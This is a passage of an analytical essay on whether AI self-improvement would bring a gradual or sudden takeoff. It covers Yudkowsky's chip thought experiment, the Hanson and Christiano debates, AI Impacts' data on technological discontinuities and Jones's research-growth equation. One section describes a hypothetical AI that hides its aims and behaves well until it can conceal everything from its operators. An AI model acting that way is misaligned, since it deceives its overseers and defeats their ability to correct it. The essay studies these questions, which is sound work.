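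The reaction depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. A reaction dies away if *k* is below one and grows on its own if *k* is above one. The last pull raised *k* to 1.0006. Fermi could predict the result because he understood uranium atoms. Yudkowsky admits that nobody understands intelligence well enough to do a similar calculation for AI, and says he doesn't mean the reactor as an analogy. The reactor does show that a regular pattern can end without any warning in the data, and that predicting when it will end takes a good model of the cause.

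### Researchers who run on the chips they design

The simplest version of the loop is a thought experiment about computer speed. Suppose human engineers double chip speed every 18 months, and are then replaced by software copies of themselves running on the chips they design. The copies take 18 months to achieve the first doubling. They then run twice as fast, so they do the next 18 months of work in nine months, and the 18 months after that in four and a half.

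| Doubling | Work, as the researchers experience it | Calendar time | Total calendar time | Speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 18 months | 18 months | 18 months | 2 times |
| 2nd | 18 months | 9 months | 27 months | 4 times |
| 3rd | 18 months | 4.5 months | 31.5 months | 8 times |
| 4th | 18 months | 2.25 months | 33.75 months | 16 times |
| 10th | 18 months | about a day | just under 36 months | 1,024 times |

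The total is

18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 18 / (1 − 1/2) = 36 months,

at which point the chips would be infinitely fast. This is the pattern of shrinking doublings again, with each one half as long as the last. The figure of 36 months also assumes that the researchers switch to faster chips only when a doubling is complete. If they upgraded continuously, their speed after *y* months of experienced time would be 2^(*y*/18). Experienced time would then follow d*y*/d*t* = 2^(*y*/18), where *t* is calendar time in months, and would reach infinity after 18/ln 2, or about 26 months.

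Yudkowsky calls this the fully naive extrapolation and doesn't believe the numbers. They require all of the following:

- **Speed.** The researchers' thinking speeds up in exact proportion to the chips. If chips improve only by doing more things in parallel, the simulated brains must be able to use the extra capacity.
- **Difficulty.** Every doubling keeps taking 18 months of experienced time. Chips must get harder to improve no faster than they did for human engineers. Yudkowsky mentions that Intel may have adjusted its research spending to keep up with Moore's law, in which case the 18 months partly reflects a business target.
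- **Physical work.** Robots, sensors, experiments and factories all speed up as much as the thinking does.
- **Growing effort.** Intel got its past doublings by putting in exponentially more researcher-hours and money. The simulated industry has to expand just as quickly per experienced year, so Yudkowsky puts the whole economy on the chips, including the customers and investors.
- **No delays.** New chips reach the researchers as soon as the design work is done.
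- **No ceiling.** The industry stays well short of the physical limits of computing.

He leaves out two ways the researchers could speed up progress, by copying themselves and by modifying themselves to be smarter. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* he writes that considering only faster minds skips the interesting part of the problem, because no number of chimpanzee-years adds up to a year of human thought.

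The infinity disappears if any fixed part of the work fails to speed up. Suppose 10% of the original 18 months, or 1.8 months, is physical work that always takes the same time. The second doubling then takes 9.9 months, the third about 5.9, and no later one can take less than 1.8. Progress approaches a steady rate ten times the old one, so a forecast that extended the human trend would still be far too slow.

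A temporary obstacle might also make little difference. Yudkowsky imagines a technical problem that would hold up human engineers for ten years. Researchers running at 64 times human speed would get past it in about eight weeks, if they could do all the necessary work at that speed.

Yudkowsky draws only a qualitative conclusion, that research should go substantially faster if its results speed up the researchers themselves. An opponent might reply that chips could get harder to improve at exactly the rate needed to cancel the speedup. He answers that if the difficulty rose smoothly and steeply enough to do that, it would also have slowed human engineers far more than anyone has observed. The difficulty would instead have to start rising sharply just when AI took over, which he considers an unreasonable coincidence.

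That is a good answer to someone who expects design problems to suddenly become harder, but it doesn't work against physical delays, which can occur without any coincidence. If AI takes over the thinking and speeds it up, but building a factory takes as long as before, construction takes up a growing share of the schedule.

More recent versions of the argument are meant to avoid these delays. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* includes a chip technology loop, in which AI does semiconductor research and existing factories make better chips, which are used to train and run better AI. This loop needs no simulated engineers or additional factories, but it still needs new chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* drops that requirement too and examines whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress on a fixed amount of hardware.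 A loop that runs entirely through software would avoid the bottlenecks some sceptics expect in designing or making hardware, but it would still need enough computing power for its experiments.

### Tools that make better tools

Hanson doubted that the loop was as new as Yudkowsky thought. They argued about it in blog posts in late 2008, later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool.

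Hanson observed that tools have always helped people improve other tools, sometimes in a circle where tool A improves B, B improves C, and C improves A. If the circle is short and each tool helps the next a lot, all of them improve quickly for a while, but the burst usually runs out. He counts at most three such bursts in history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

UberTool claims to have found an especially good set of tools. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. The potential profit is so large that even a tiny chance of success might justify investing. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even that chance.

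Hanson then gave the real example of Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. Engelbart understood very early what those tools would look like, and he led a skilled team that spent years making them. In 1968, they publicly demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext. Engelbart never claimed that his team would take over the world, but Hanson thought that if the UberTool plan could work for anyone, it should have worked for Engelbart. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team broke up. Even with their own tools, they don't seem to have become radically more productive, including at making tools.

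Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. If nobody would believe in UberTool, he asked, why believe that a small team of AIs could rapidly improve themselves and take over?

This is a serious objection to the idea that one project will leave everyone else behind, but it gives little support to the rule that things change slowly. The three bursts he mentions are exceptions to that rule, and he expects another. One reader of the debate remarked that Engelbart's tools more or less did take over the world, since everyone now uses them, but they didn't make Engelbart's team powerful.

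Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was very weak because it ran through human brains. A word processor makes it easier to move text around, but the writer still has to think of good sentences. Suppose Engelbart expected better tools to make people 20% more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of the work is fighting with a typewriter. The real gain would be 2%, and the thinking that leads to the next tool would be no easier. A small team also gets most of its technology from outside. If it creates 1% of the progress it depends on, making the team 50% more productive speeds up that progress by only 0.5%.

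By contrast, an AI that improves the algorithms it thinks with has improved the researcher. Yudkowsky compares the two cases to spending the returns on an investment and reinvesting them. If someone who earns $100,000 a year buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year and spends the payments, their income rises only once, by $500. If they reinvest the payments, their income keeps growing, and each increase makes the next one larger.

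Yudkowsky also proposes testing how strong a loop is by artificially improving its output and seeing how much faster further improvement becomes. He guesses that if Intel's engineers in 2008 had been limited to computers from 1998, the next doubling would have taken 19 months instead of 18, and that with computers from 2018, in sealed boxes they couldn't learn from, it would have taken 17. But if the engineers were themselves software, chips from six doublings ahead would make them work 64 times as fast.

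This test is the most useful part of his reply because it turns a dispute about whether humanity is "already" self-improving into a question that can be answered with numbers. But his own answer for Intel was only a guess, and neither he nor Hanson produced any measurements. A commenter objected that engineers can't design modern chips without modern computers, since they have to simulate the design before making it. Yudkowsky replied that Intel could link many old computers at a small cost relative to its income, but he allowed that simulating the physics of new chip technology might be a problem. Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really thought that modern tools had made office workers only 10% more productive than in 1950, even at creating better computer tools.

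Better measurements of how much computers have helped researchers could greatly strengthen or weaken the exception argument. If computers have already made human researchers several times as productive, the historical trend includes a fairly strong loop, and AI would strengthen that existing loop. If Yudkowsky's guess is about right, the trend includes almost no loop and provides little evidence of what a strong one would do. AI research today falls somewhere between his two cases, because AI does part of the work and people do the rest.

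Yudkowsky doesn't think every self-improvement loop takes off. Whether a loop keeps going depends on how quickly its returns diminish. A compiler (a program that translates code into a form the computer can run) can optimise its own code and run perhaps 50% faster, but optimising it again gains nothing. In the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he says that most AIs would not take off, and that a loop with poor enough returns can be slower than ordinary progress.

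### Whether to trust new concepts

In comments on the same post, Hanson called the model itself "extremely stark" and said it left out things that even the simplest standard growth models include. He also pointed out that factors can encourage one another in a loop without making growth accelerate.

Hanson's more general complaint, which was also behind his rule for choosing reference classes, was that Yudkowsky relied on untested concepts. In a post that Yudkowsky quotes at length, Hanson wrote that people should try new concepts on familiar things first, then apply the ones that work to the distant future. In his words, "Far is just the wrong place to try new things." Years later, in *Vet Abstractions*, he described this as his main criticism of discussions of AI risk, and recommended collecting examples and checking which of the abstract claims hold for them.

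Yudkowsky conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data, and that curves nobody can observe directly leave plenty of room for error. But he didn't think sticking to familiar measurements was any safer. Because economists know a lot about the effects of adding workers, Hanson had modelled a future economy in which people can cheaply copy human-level minds. The model left out faster, larger and better-designed minds. Yudkowsky thought all three would increase growth, and that the estimate was therefore bound to be too low. Hanson replied that every model omits important things, and that omitting them didn't mean he considered them negligible.

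Yudkowsky also described a kind of model that could pass Hanson's test. In 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue ran at 11.8 billion operations per second and was rated about 2,700. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, was rated about 3,200 on roughly a fifth of the computing power. A graph of chess ratings by year shows only that they went up. A model that treats computing power and programmers' work as separate causes could predict what happens when one grows and the other doesn't, and existing programs could be used to check it. Yudkowsky proposed testing such models against many historical records at once, but he left most of the work to others.

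Hanson's demand seems reasonable, and it affects some parts of the argument much more than others. Economists have long applied the Lucas critique to familiar problems, so nobody needs an untested theory of intelligence to accept that old rates may stop holding when AI does the research. But predicting the new rates requires numbers for how much improvements in AI speed up research and how quickly the research gets harder, and Yudkowsky didn't have them.

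### What remains in dispute

Deep learning, in which a program learns from large amounts of data instead of following rules that people write, made some of the 2008 debate look dated. Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked back on the debate in a 2022 post, *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* They were responding to critics who thought the institute had paid far too much attention to self-improvement.

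They say that many people at the time believed AI could never be much smarter than humans, or that growth would continue as usual even if it was. Self-improvement was a simple argument against both beliefs. They have mainly changed their minds about the order of events, and now think that people may build AI that can do extraordinary things before it does much to improve itself. They still consider the original argument sound, and cite AlphaZero, a program that became much better than any human at several board games.

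AlphaZero is good evidence that human ability isn't a ceiling, at least in board games, but weak evidence about the pace of research. Human researchers designed AlphaZero, and the program didn't design its successor, so its success doesn't show whether the old rates hold once AI does the research.

A later reviewer disputed their account of the history. In the 2000s, the institute (under an earlier name) planned to build a "seed AI", a system that would start small and improve itself. The reviewer takes this plan to show that self-improvement was central to what they expected, and not just a convenient argument against sceptics. If so, the arrival of powerful AI through deep learning counts against that forecast, though it doesn't refute the broader claim that AI could speed up AI research.

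Paul Christiano accepted this general claim in the comments, and pointed out that Hanson had always accepted it too. But he expected self-improvement to look like ordinary research, with AI gradually taking over more of the work because weaker systems come first. He disagreed that AI would cross a threshold like the one in Fermi's reactor, with little happening before it and everything happening after. According to another comment in the thread, even a very weak system can have a *k* above one. If each improvement leads to more than one further improvement, but finding them takes ten years, nobody will see an explosion any time soon.

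Soares replied that his disagreement with Christiano didn't really depend on self-improvement. He expected AI to cross some important threshold, like the one he thinks humans crossed and chimpanzees didn't, and self-improvement might or might not be part of it. He added that he and Yudkowsky had perhaps confused this kind of threshold with the one for self-improvement, and apologised if so.

None of them argued that progress would continue at its old rate after AI had taken over the research, but they disagreed about how the change would happen and how long it would take. Even people who expect it to be fast have become more cautious about the idea of an overnight takeoff. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, few people still find that plausible, because experiments and training runs take time, but a takeoff could still happen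 within months.

The exception argument establishes that the rule could fail. Human researchers made all the progress in the historical record, so that record alone can't rule out a sharp acceleration once AI does their work. Whether the rule will fail depends on how much researchers' speed and ability determine the pace of research, and on how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

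## Whether AI progress will come gradually or in a jump

If AI takes over AI research and progress no longer continues at its past rate, it might speed up over several years, with each system somewhat more helpful to researchers than the last. Progress might also look fairly ordinary until one system is suddenly far better than any before it. There is historical evidence on how often technologies improve in sudden jumps, and Christiano and Yudkowsky have argued at length about whether AI will.

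### Jumps in past technologies

To get a baseline for AI, AI Impacts tried to count such jumps in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it kept extending until 2020. The group calls a sudden leap above an earlier trend a *discontinuity* and measures the leap in years of progress at the earlier rate.

AI Impacts (2019) started with about ninety suggestions of technologies in which progress might have jumped. Some came from answers to questions on Facebook and Quora, or from responses to a bounty on the group's website. The researchers found others by searching Google Images for graphs that looked abrupt. They haven't finished looking into around fifty of them. For the rest, they picked something measurable, such as the amount of cotton one person can gin in a day, and collected data on it.

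AI Impacts then compared each new data point with the average rate of progress before it. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by 2 units a year, and now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate but took only five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts counts anything over 10 years as substantial and anything over 100 as large. Many old records are sparse or noisy, so a researcher also judged whether each jump clearly broke with an established trend, and called it *robust* if it did.

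| | 10 years or more | 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|
| Trends with at least one jump, out of 38 | 20 | 15 |
| Trends with at least one robust jump | 16 | 12 |
| Number of jumps | 88 | 39 |
| Number of robust jumps | 20 | 14 |

Ten events produced all 14 of the large, robust jumps. They were the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, two telegraph cables across the Atlantic, the first non-stop flight across it, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, a German gun that shelled Paris from 75 miles away, the first intercontinental missile and a superconductor that works at unusually high temperatures. Several famous inventions, such as penicillin, are not on the list. Penicillin caused no sudden break in the trend of American deaths from syphilis. Chess programs' ratings rose so smoothly that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out.

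In 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a converted bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland at an average of 106 knots. The ocean liner record, set in 1909, was about 26 knots. AI Impacts puts the jump at 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. Assuming a straight-line trend, that figure corresponds to ships gaining about 0.22 knots a year. At that pace, ships would have taken about 361 years to gain the 80 knots that the flight added, and subtracting the ten years since the last record gives 351.

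Planes got faster year by year. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains that the Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could already fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of the best liner of 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships, but it couldn't fly nearly that far. Improvements in planes' speed didn't affect the Atlantic record until their range reached the necessary 1,600 miles or so, and then they all showed up at once.

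The intercontinental missile of 1957 was similar. An unpowered projectile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to get across the Atlantic, so a slower missile couldn't have made the crossing. People couldn't have predicted this jump from the record for crossing times alone, but Grace thinks those watching the steady improvement in rockets plausibly could have.

Nuclear weapons caused the most extreme jump of the three. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from around half as powerful as TNT by weight to about twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were around 4,500 times as powerful, which AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts at about 7,000 years of progress. But the same page reports no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 prices, an additional bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, while TNT cost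 about $10,400 a ton. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a post on the forum GreaterWrong, estimates that nuclear weapons cost about as much as equivalent firebombing during the war and a tenth as much by 1950, which would be very fast progress, but over several years.

Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that this jump in the power of weapons is separate from Fermi's reactor, though people often mention the two together. Yudkowsky's comparisons are with the reactor, whereas the jump came mostly from the enormous gap between nuclear and chemical energy.

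### What the base rate can support

About 32% of the trends had a large, robust jump at some point, and the average rate was 0.1% per trend per year. At that rate, an ordinary trend would have about a 1% chance of such a jump over ten years.

AI Impacts deliberately looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped, so 32% is at best an upper bound for an arbitrary trend over a similar stretch of history, and it shouldn't be read as the actual chance for AI. The group says it wanted to learn how easy large jumps are to find and where they tend to occur, and that measuring their frequency properly would have required a well-defined set of trends with good data, which hardly exists. It also examined some trends over fairly short periods and may have missed jumps outside them. After the project, Grace thought large jumps were more common than she had believed, though still not that common.

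The number of jumps also depends heavily on what is measured. Jumps were most frequent in what AI Impacts calls product features, such as the size of a ship, which are desirable but aren't the main point of the product. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 averaged 0.7. Six trends came closer to measuring how well a product does its main job, and they had two jumps in total, neither large. Six trends is a small sample, but the result fits the idea that progress is smoother on things people are seriously trying to improve.

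The size of a jump also depends on which trend the forecaster fits to the earlier data. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and AI Impacts counts it as a jump of around 400 years of progress at the earlier rate, assuming ships had been growing linearly or exponentially. But the growth of British warships was closer to hyperbolic, with ever-shorter doubling times. On that curve the jump is only 11 or 13 years, so someone who expected acceleration would have been much less surprised.

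Another problem with applying the count to AI is that it measures jumps in years of earlier progress. That makes sense for comparing pyramids with telegraphs, but it makes very large jumps look small in anything that already improves quickly. If some measure of AI doubles every four months, an overnight leap worth three years of progress would multiply it by 512. AI Impacts wouldn't count that as even a moderate discontinuity, because the smallest leap it counts is ten years, which here would be about a billion-fold. So even if leaps of ten years or more are rare, AI could still advance in a way that would look extremely sudden to everybody involved.

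The study shows that technologies sometimes jump, but these cases are exceptions, so people who expect a jump in AI have reason to explain why AI would be one of them. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts says it has found no good argument for putting the chance of a large jump in AI above the very low base rate for technology in general, but it considers the question open.

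Of the 38 trends, 15 had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors had been rising by about 0.4 degrees a year, and rose by 5.7 degrees a year after its big jump in 1987. Grace describes the link between jumps and changes in rate as a quick observation that someone should check. If it holds up, a jump is often the start of a faster trend, and someone who dismissed it as a one-off would keep underestimating progress.

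### Why Christiano expects a weaker version first

Christiano set out his case in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. In September 2021, Yudkowsky replied to it point by point, and the two then argued over chat for several hours. The argument is short:

1. A somewhat worse version of a technology is easier to build than the best version.
2. A somewhat worse version of an incredibly powerful AI would still be very valuable.
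3. Many people with plenty of money are looking for valuable AI, so somebody will build the worse version as soon as they can.
4. So AI that greatly changes the world will come before AI that could take it over.

Christiano frames this in terms of investment. If someone can raise a given sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth raising half as much to train one that would only transform the world, because the investors would get six months of enormous profits.

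Christiano's argument depends mostly on the third step. He accepts that new competitors can leap ahead in fields nobody has spent much on. He thinks this happened in Go, where individual programmers held the records until the AI company DeepMind built AlphaGo with a large team and a large budget. He expected AI research to be much more crowded by the time it mattered. His rough guess in 2021 was that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research, and he expected this to grow to trillions. In a field that crowded, somebody would already have found the easy improvements.

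Christiano applies the same reasoning to self-improvement. Before any AI is great at AI research, some AI will be mediocre at it. At some point, people and AI together will make progress twice as fast as people would alone. The next doubling of speed might take six months and the one after that three. Christiano accepts where these shrinking doubling times lead, but he objects to the idea that nothing much happens until an AI can double its abilities in seconds. AI would overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they are, and at that point a doubling would take something like a year. He told Yudkowsky that if one AI could explosively improve itself in a day, an earlier one could have done it in a month, and the earlier one would have started the explosion.

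This seems right as long as developers use the earlier system. Christiano himself thinks a sudden takeoff is very likely if people refuse to use AI to speed up AI research, or can't for some reason unrelated to its abilities, and then one day start. He also said he would move closer to Yudkowsky's view if spending on AI research leapt from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano, the gradualist in the debate, gives about a one-in-three chance to a fast takeoff.

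Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, which also provides a way to test the disagreement. He also expects output to double over an eight-year period before it first doubles in two years.

This "slow" takeoff would be faster than any growth on record. World output was growing by 3 or 4% a year when the two men argued, and even an eight-year doubling requires about 9% a year. The fastest doubling in the earlier historical series took around 15 years. A four-year doubling would be almost four times as fast, and in Christiano's scenario it would serve as a warning before output doubles in a single year.

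AI Impacts applied the same ratio to the past, checking whether each time the economy first doubled within some shorter period, it had already completed a doubling within four times that period. The data since the year 0 easily meet this test. The sharpest change was from a doubling that took about 600 years to one that took about 200, a factor of three. Growth in Christiano's slow takeoff would therefore be abnormally fast, though the acceleration wouldn't be abnormally abrupt.

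### Apes and humans

Yudkowsky's main reply is that an almost-finished technology can be almost useless. He asked where to find a cryptocurrency that came out a year before Bitcoin, had all but one of its ideas, and handled a tenth as many transactions. He asked the same about a company that had 95% of Amazon's ideas and is now worth a tenth as much.

Yudkowsky's most important example is the step from apes to humans. Chimpanzees, he says, have at least 95% of the brain technology that humans have, but nowhere near 10% of the impact. Evolution selected our ancestors for things like chipping hand axes and outwitting each other. It didn't select for the ability to do nuclear physics, but the brains it produced were general enough to build nuclear power stations. Since evolution works by adding a fairly small number of genes, he infers that a small improvement to the right design can add a huge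 range of abilities at once. He thinks AI developers could come across such an improvement too.

Christiano considers this the best argument for a fast takeoff but still a weak one. Evolution was optimising chimpanzees for short-term survival and reproduction. Scientific ability did little for either, so chimpanzees are nearly useless at science. AI developers, by contrast, will be trying to make their systems useful all along. If general reasoning is as valuable as Yudkowsky thinks, they will accept slower and more expensive systems to get it early, while it's still crude. The AI equivalent of a chimpanzee would then be bad at research but still good enough to be worth using.

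Yudkowsky replied that this explains why AI might differ from evolution but doesn't show that it will differ in the way Christiano's argument requires. He found it very plausible that the first AI with general reasoning would be simpler and weaker than a human brain. But its developers might then give it a hundred times the computing power, and he saw no reason why it should take several more years to become dangerous. It might also start with skills early humans lacked, such as writing code.

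*Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticizes Christiano's answer, but it describes its own arguments as speculative and reports that writing it caused only a small update towards a very fast takeoff. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* takes Christiano's side for a different reason. On its account, the human takeoff came when people began to pass on what they had learned. An enormous amount of learning that had mostly been lost with each death could suddenly build up over many lifetimes.

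AI research doesn't seem to have a reserve like that. Developers do train each new model from scratch, which wastes the computation used to train earlier ones, but each leading model uses several times as much computation as the last. If the factor is ten, all the earlier models together used about 11% as much as the new one (1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1000 + …), so recovering all of it would hardly help. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will repeat the human takeoff by the same route, though some other threshold remains possible.

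I think the ape comparison shows that a threshold is possible, and Christiano's answer shows why it might not apply to AI. Neither man can say much about how likely a threshold is, because there is only one example. *Foom and Doom 1* points out that if takeoff is smooth, something that takes a long time to fix must be holding back progress. A gradualist can argue that any single ingredient won't matter much because something else will be the bottleneck, but can't argue this about every ingredient.

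### Smooth measures that people find afterwards

Yudkowsky accepts that a suitable graph would be smooth. He expects that even after the most sudden takeoff, people will find earlier systems that seem to lead up to the last one. Fermi's reactor, for example, was already close to its threshold an hour before reaching it. The Wright brothers also built prototypes, but none flew 80% slower than the final plane.

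He thinks these precursors are useless as a warning if their effects are nothing like those of the finished product. For example, an AI that wants to act behind its operators' backs but can hide only 95% of what it does would expect to get caught, so it would behave well. It would act once it could hide everything. Its operators would see only good behaviour until then, even though its ability to hide might have improved gradually.

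Christiano replied that people can choose the measures in advance. For almost any task, they can track how much computing power AI needs, or how good the results are for a fixed budget. For Go, he would have looked at how playing strength rose with time and research spending. He predicted that the graph would be reasonably smooth after accounting for DeepMind's budget, and that AlphaGo was ahead by a few years or so. He called this more of a prediction than an explanation because he hadn't checked the data in detail. Yudkowsky thought the measurements would be interesting but doubted that they tracked anything important. He didn't know what to put on the vertical axis of a graph of "real" AI progress.

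The flight across the Atlantic supports both sides. People could have followed a smooth trend years ahead of time, but only by watching the speed and range of planes, and the obvious thing to watch was the record for ocean crossings. The Great Eastern is a better example for Yudkowsky, since it's suspiciously easy to remove a 400-year jump by picking a different curve afterwards. A smooth trend is much stronger evidence of continuity if someone chose the measure beforehand.

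Christiano also thought it was partly up to Yudkowsky to make predictions. If weird prototypes can go straight from doing nothing to changing the world, there should be smaller examples of this in AI before the end, and Yudkowsky should be willing to predict some. Yudkowsky offered the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which performed far better than researchers in the field expected. Christiano didn't know how valuable it was or how many people had been working on the problem, but guessed that its value was fairly small. He wasn't surprised that a few projects picked for their success had done well, though a project that produced something worth far more than it cost would surprise him.

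### AI that doesn't show up in output

Yudkowsky also thinks Christiano's test could fail for reasons unrelated to the technology. He says researchers can already design a vaccine in a day and the rest of the delay is paperwork, so an AI that designed one in an hour would make no real difference. He expects regulators to hold up self-driving cars and AI-built houses in the same way, so weaker AI would barely affect world output before an AI arrived that could ignore regulators. In one of his examples, a company builds a true self-driving car, but the same technology ends the world before the company gets permission to sell the car, which would have taken a few more years.

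Christiano thought it unlikely that every country would refuse. He said AI could help produce factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines in large quantities. He also thought AI companies could reach a few hundred billion dollars of yearly revenue just by taking over existing spending on technology research. Clearly, AI could improve gradually while output hardly changes, though how much slow adoption matters is a separate question.

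The test can fail even without regulators. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that if AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, total output is just human output plus AI output. Suppose human output stays at 100 and AI output starts out tiny and multiplies by a constant factor *g* every year. AI progress is then perfectly smooth. The first one-year doubling of total output starts when AI output *A* satisfies

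100 + *gA* = 2(100 + *A*), so *A* = 100 / (*g* − 2).

For Christiano's takeoff to count as slow, total output must already have doubled over an earlier four-year period.

| AI output multiplies each year by | Total output when the first one-year doubling starts | Total output four years before that | Growth over the four years | Slow by Christiano's test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 300 | 105 | 2.9-fold | Yes |
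| 4 | 150 | 100 | 1.5-fold | No |
| 10 | 112.5 | 100 | 1.1-fold | No |

The cut-off is a growth factor of just under three. If AI output grows faster than that, the takeoff counts as fast even without a jump. Perfect substitution is a strong assumption, and the effects would probably appear earlier if AI needed people for part of the work. Still, the calculation shows that the test measures more than continuity. Someone who expects gradual AI progress could easily lose a bet about world output, and a win for Yudkowsky on this test wouldn't prove that AI had crossed a threshold.

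### Looking for a bet

Christiano was annoyed that Yudkowsky kept describing recent progress as a surprise to people with gradualist views. He said that people can't claim later events proved them right unless they made a prediction beforehand. So the two spent much of the chat looking for something to bet on.

Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to agree on a bet about Codex, a programming assistant that OpenAI had just released. Christiano expected its annual income to climb quickly to some starting point below $10 million and then double every year. Yudkowsky wouldn't have been very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or took a massive leap within two. He thought he might be talked into betting on "literally anything else" against Christiano's specific forecast, but they couldn't agree on how to tell smooth income growth from sudden jumps. Slow adoption might hide a jump in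 ability, and competition might keep earnings far below the product's value.

They also considered economic growth. Christiano thought that if AI was going to end the world, world output would very likely grow by 10% in some year first. Yudkowsky agreed that growth like this, clearly caused by AI, would fit Christiano's story much better than his own. But if it never came, Yudkowsky could only win a bet on it once the world had ended. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's view predicted crazy things at the end and nothing in particular before it.

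Yudkowsky's view is hard to test, which is an important weakness. It may still be true, but he can't take much credit when ordinary AI progress turns out to be impressive. Christiano didn't object to a disagreement that made no difference until late in the process, as long as Yudkowsky didn't also claim a good record of predictions.

In a later exchange, in November 2021, they found that their forecasts did differ on whether an AI would be capable of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. The Olympiad is a yearly contest in which the world's best school students try to solve six very hard problems. Yudkowsky put the probability above 16%. Christiano, after looking at past problems and medal thresholds, put it below 8%.

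In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced that their AI systems had achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so Yudkowsky had the better forecast. Each system solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold. The contest's coordinators marked Google DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI had former medallists mark its own.

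It may not have been much better, since both men gave only limits on their probabilities. If we treat those limits as their actual probabilities, Yudkowsky considered the result twice as likely as Christiano did, so it should double the odds in favour of his view. A reader who gave both views equal credence should move to about 67% for Yudkowsky's, and one who gave his view 20% should move to about 33%.

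This update is mostly about how quickly AI would get good at mathematics and has little to do with whether AI takeoff will involve a jump. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems had already reached silver-medal level, one point short of gold, although they took far longer than the contestants on some problems. A slightly worse version did come first, as Christiano would have predicted, but the better one followed within a year. The contest also didn't involve AI research, regulators or effects on the economy, which are what the two men mainly disagree about.

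Christiano wrongly expected slower progress on the Olympiad, but his argument about takeoff doesn't depend on progress being slow. The post *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* describes his view as "continuous, but fast". He sees AI as one more step in a history of accelerating growth, with no sudden jump in either the level of technology or its rate of improvement. He still holds that big changes pass through intermediate stages, but no longer that things change slowly. He expects the intermediate stages of an AI takeoff to include the fastest economic growth in history.

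## When a self-improvement loop speeds up and when it fades

Christiano expects the doubling times of AI progress to shrink once AI does much of the research. That will happen only if better AI speeds up research by more than the increasing difficulty of research slows it down. Economists first weighed these two effects for human research, and most recent models of self-improving AI start from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995.

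### Jones's equation

In these models, the quantity that grows is usually *algorithmic efficiency*, written *A*. If a new training method gets the same results with half the computing power, *A* has doubled. Jones's equation gives the speed at which researchers raise it:

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

Here *L* is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

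The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling them makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them do the same work or get in each other's way.

The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β). If β is 0.4, every doubling of *A* cuts the growth rate by about a quarter, so a fixed number of researchers will improve *A* by a smaller percentage each year.

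Growth stays steady only if the workforce grows fast enough to cancel this decline. For that to happen, λ times the growth rate of the workforce must equal β times the growth rate of *A*, so *A* grows λ/β times as fast as the workforce. This ratio is the *return to research*, the percentage gain in efficiency from 1% more research effort after accounting for diminishing returns. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the return is 1.5.

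Jones suggested that technology had sustained its own growth indirectly, by supporting a larger population that could supply more researchers. Raising and training a human researcher takes decades, whereas an AI company can start another copy of a model as soon as a computer is available.

### When AI supplies the labour

Suppose AI can do all of the research as well as people can. Doubling *A* then lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Research labour becomes computing power times efficiency, *L* = *CA*, and Jones's equation turns into

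d*A*/d*t* = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(1+λ−β)

Ord notes that Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, used this step in 1985. The new power of *A*, 1 + λ − β, is the *growth exponent*. If computing power stays fixed and the exponent is below one, each doubling takes longer than the last and the loop fades. With the same fixed computing power, doublings take equal time if the exponent is one and get shorter if it is above one.

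Each doubling takes 2^(1−exponent) times as long as the one before. The table shows the results for a first doubling of 12 months and illustrative values of λ and β.

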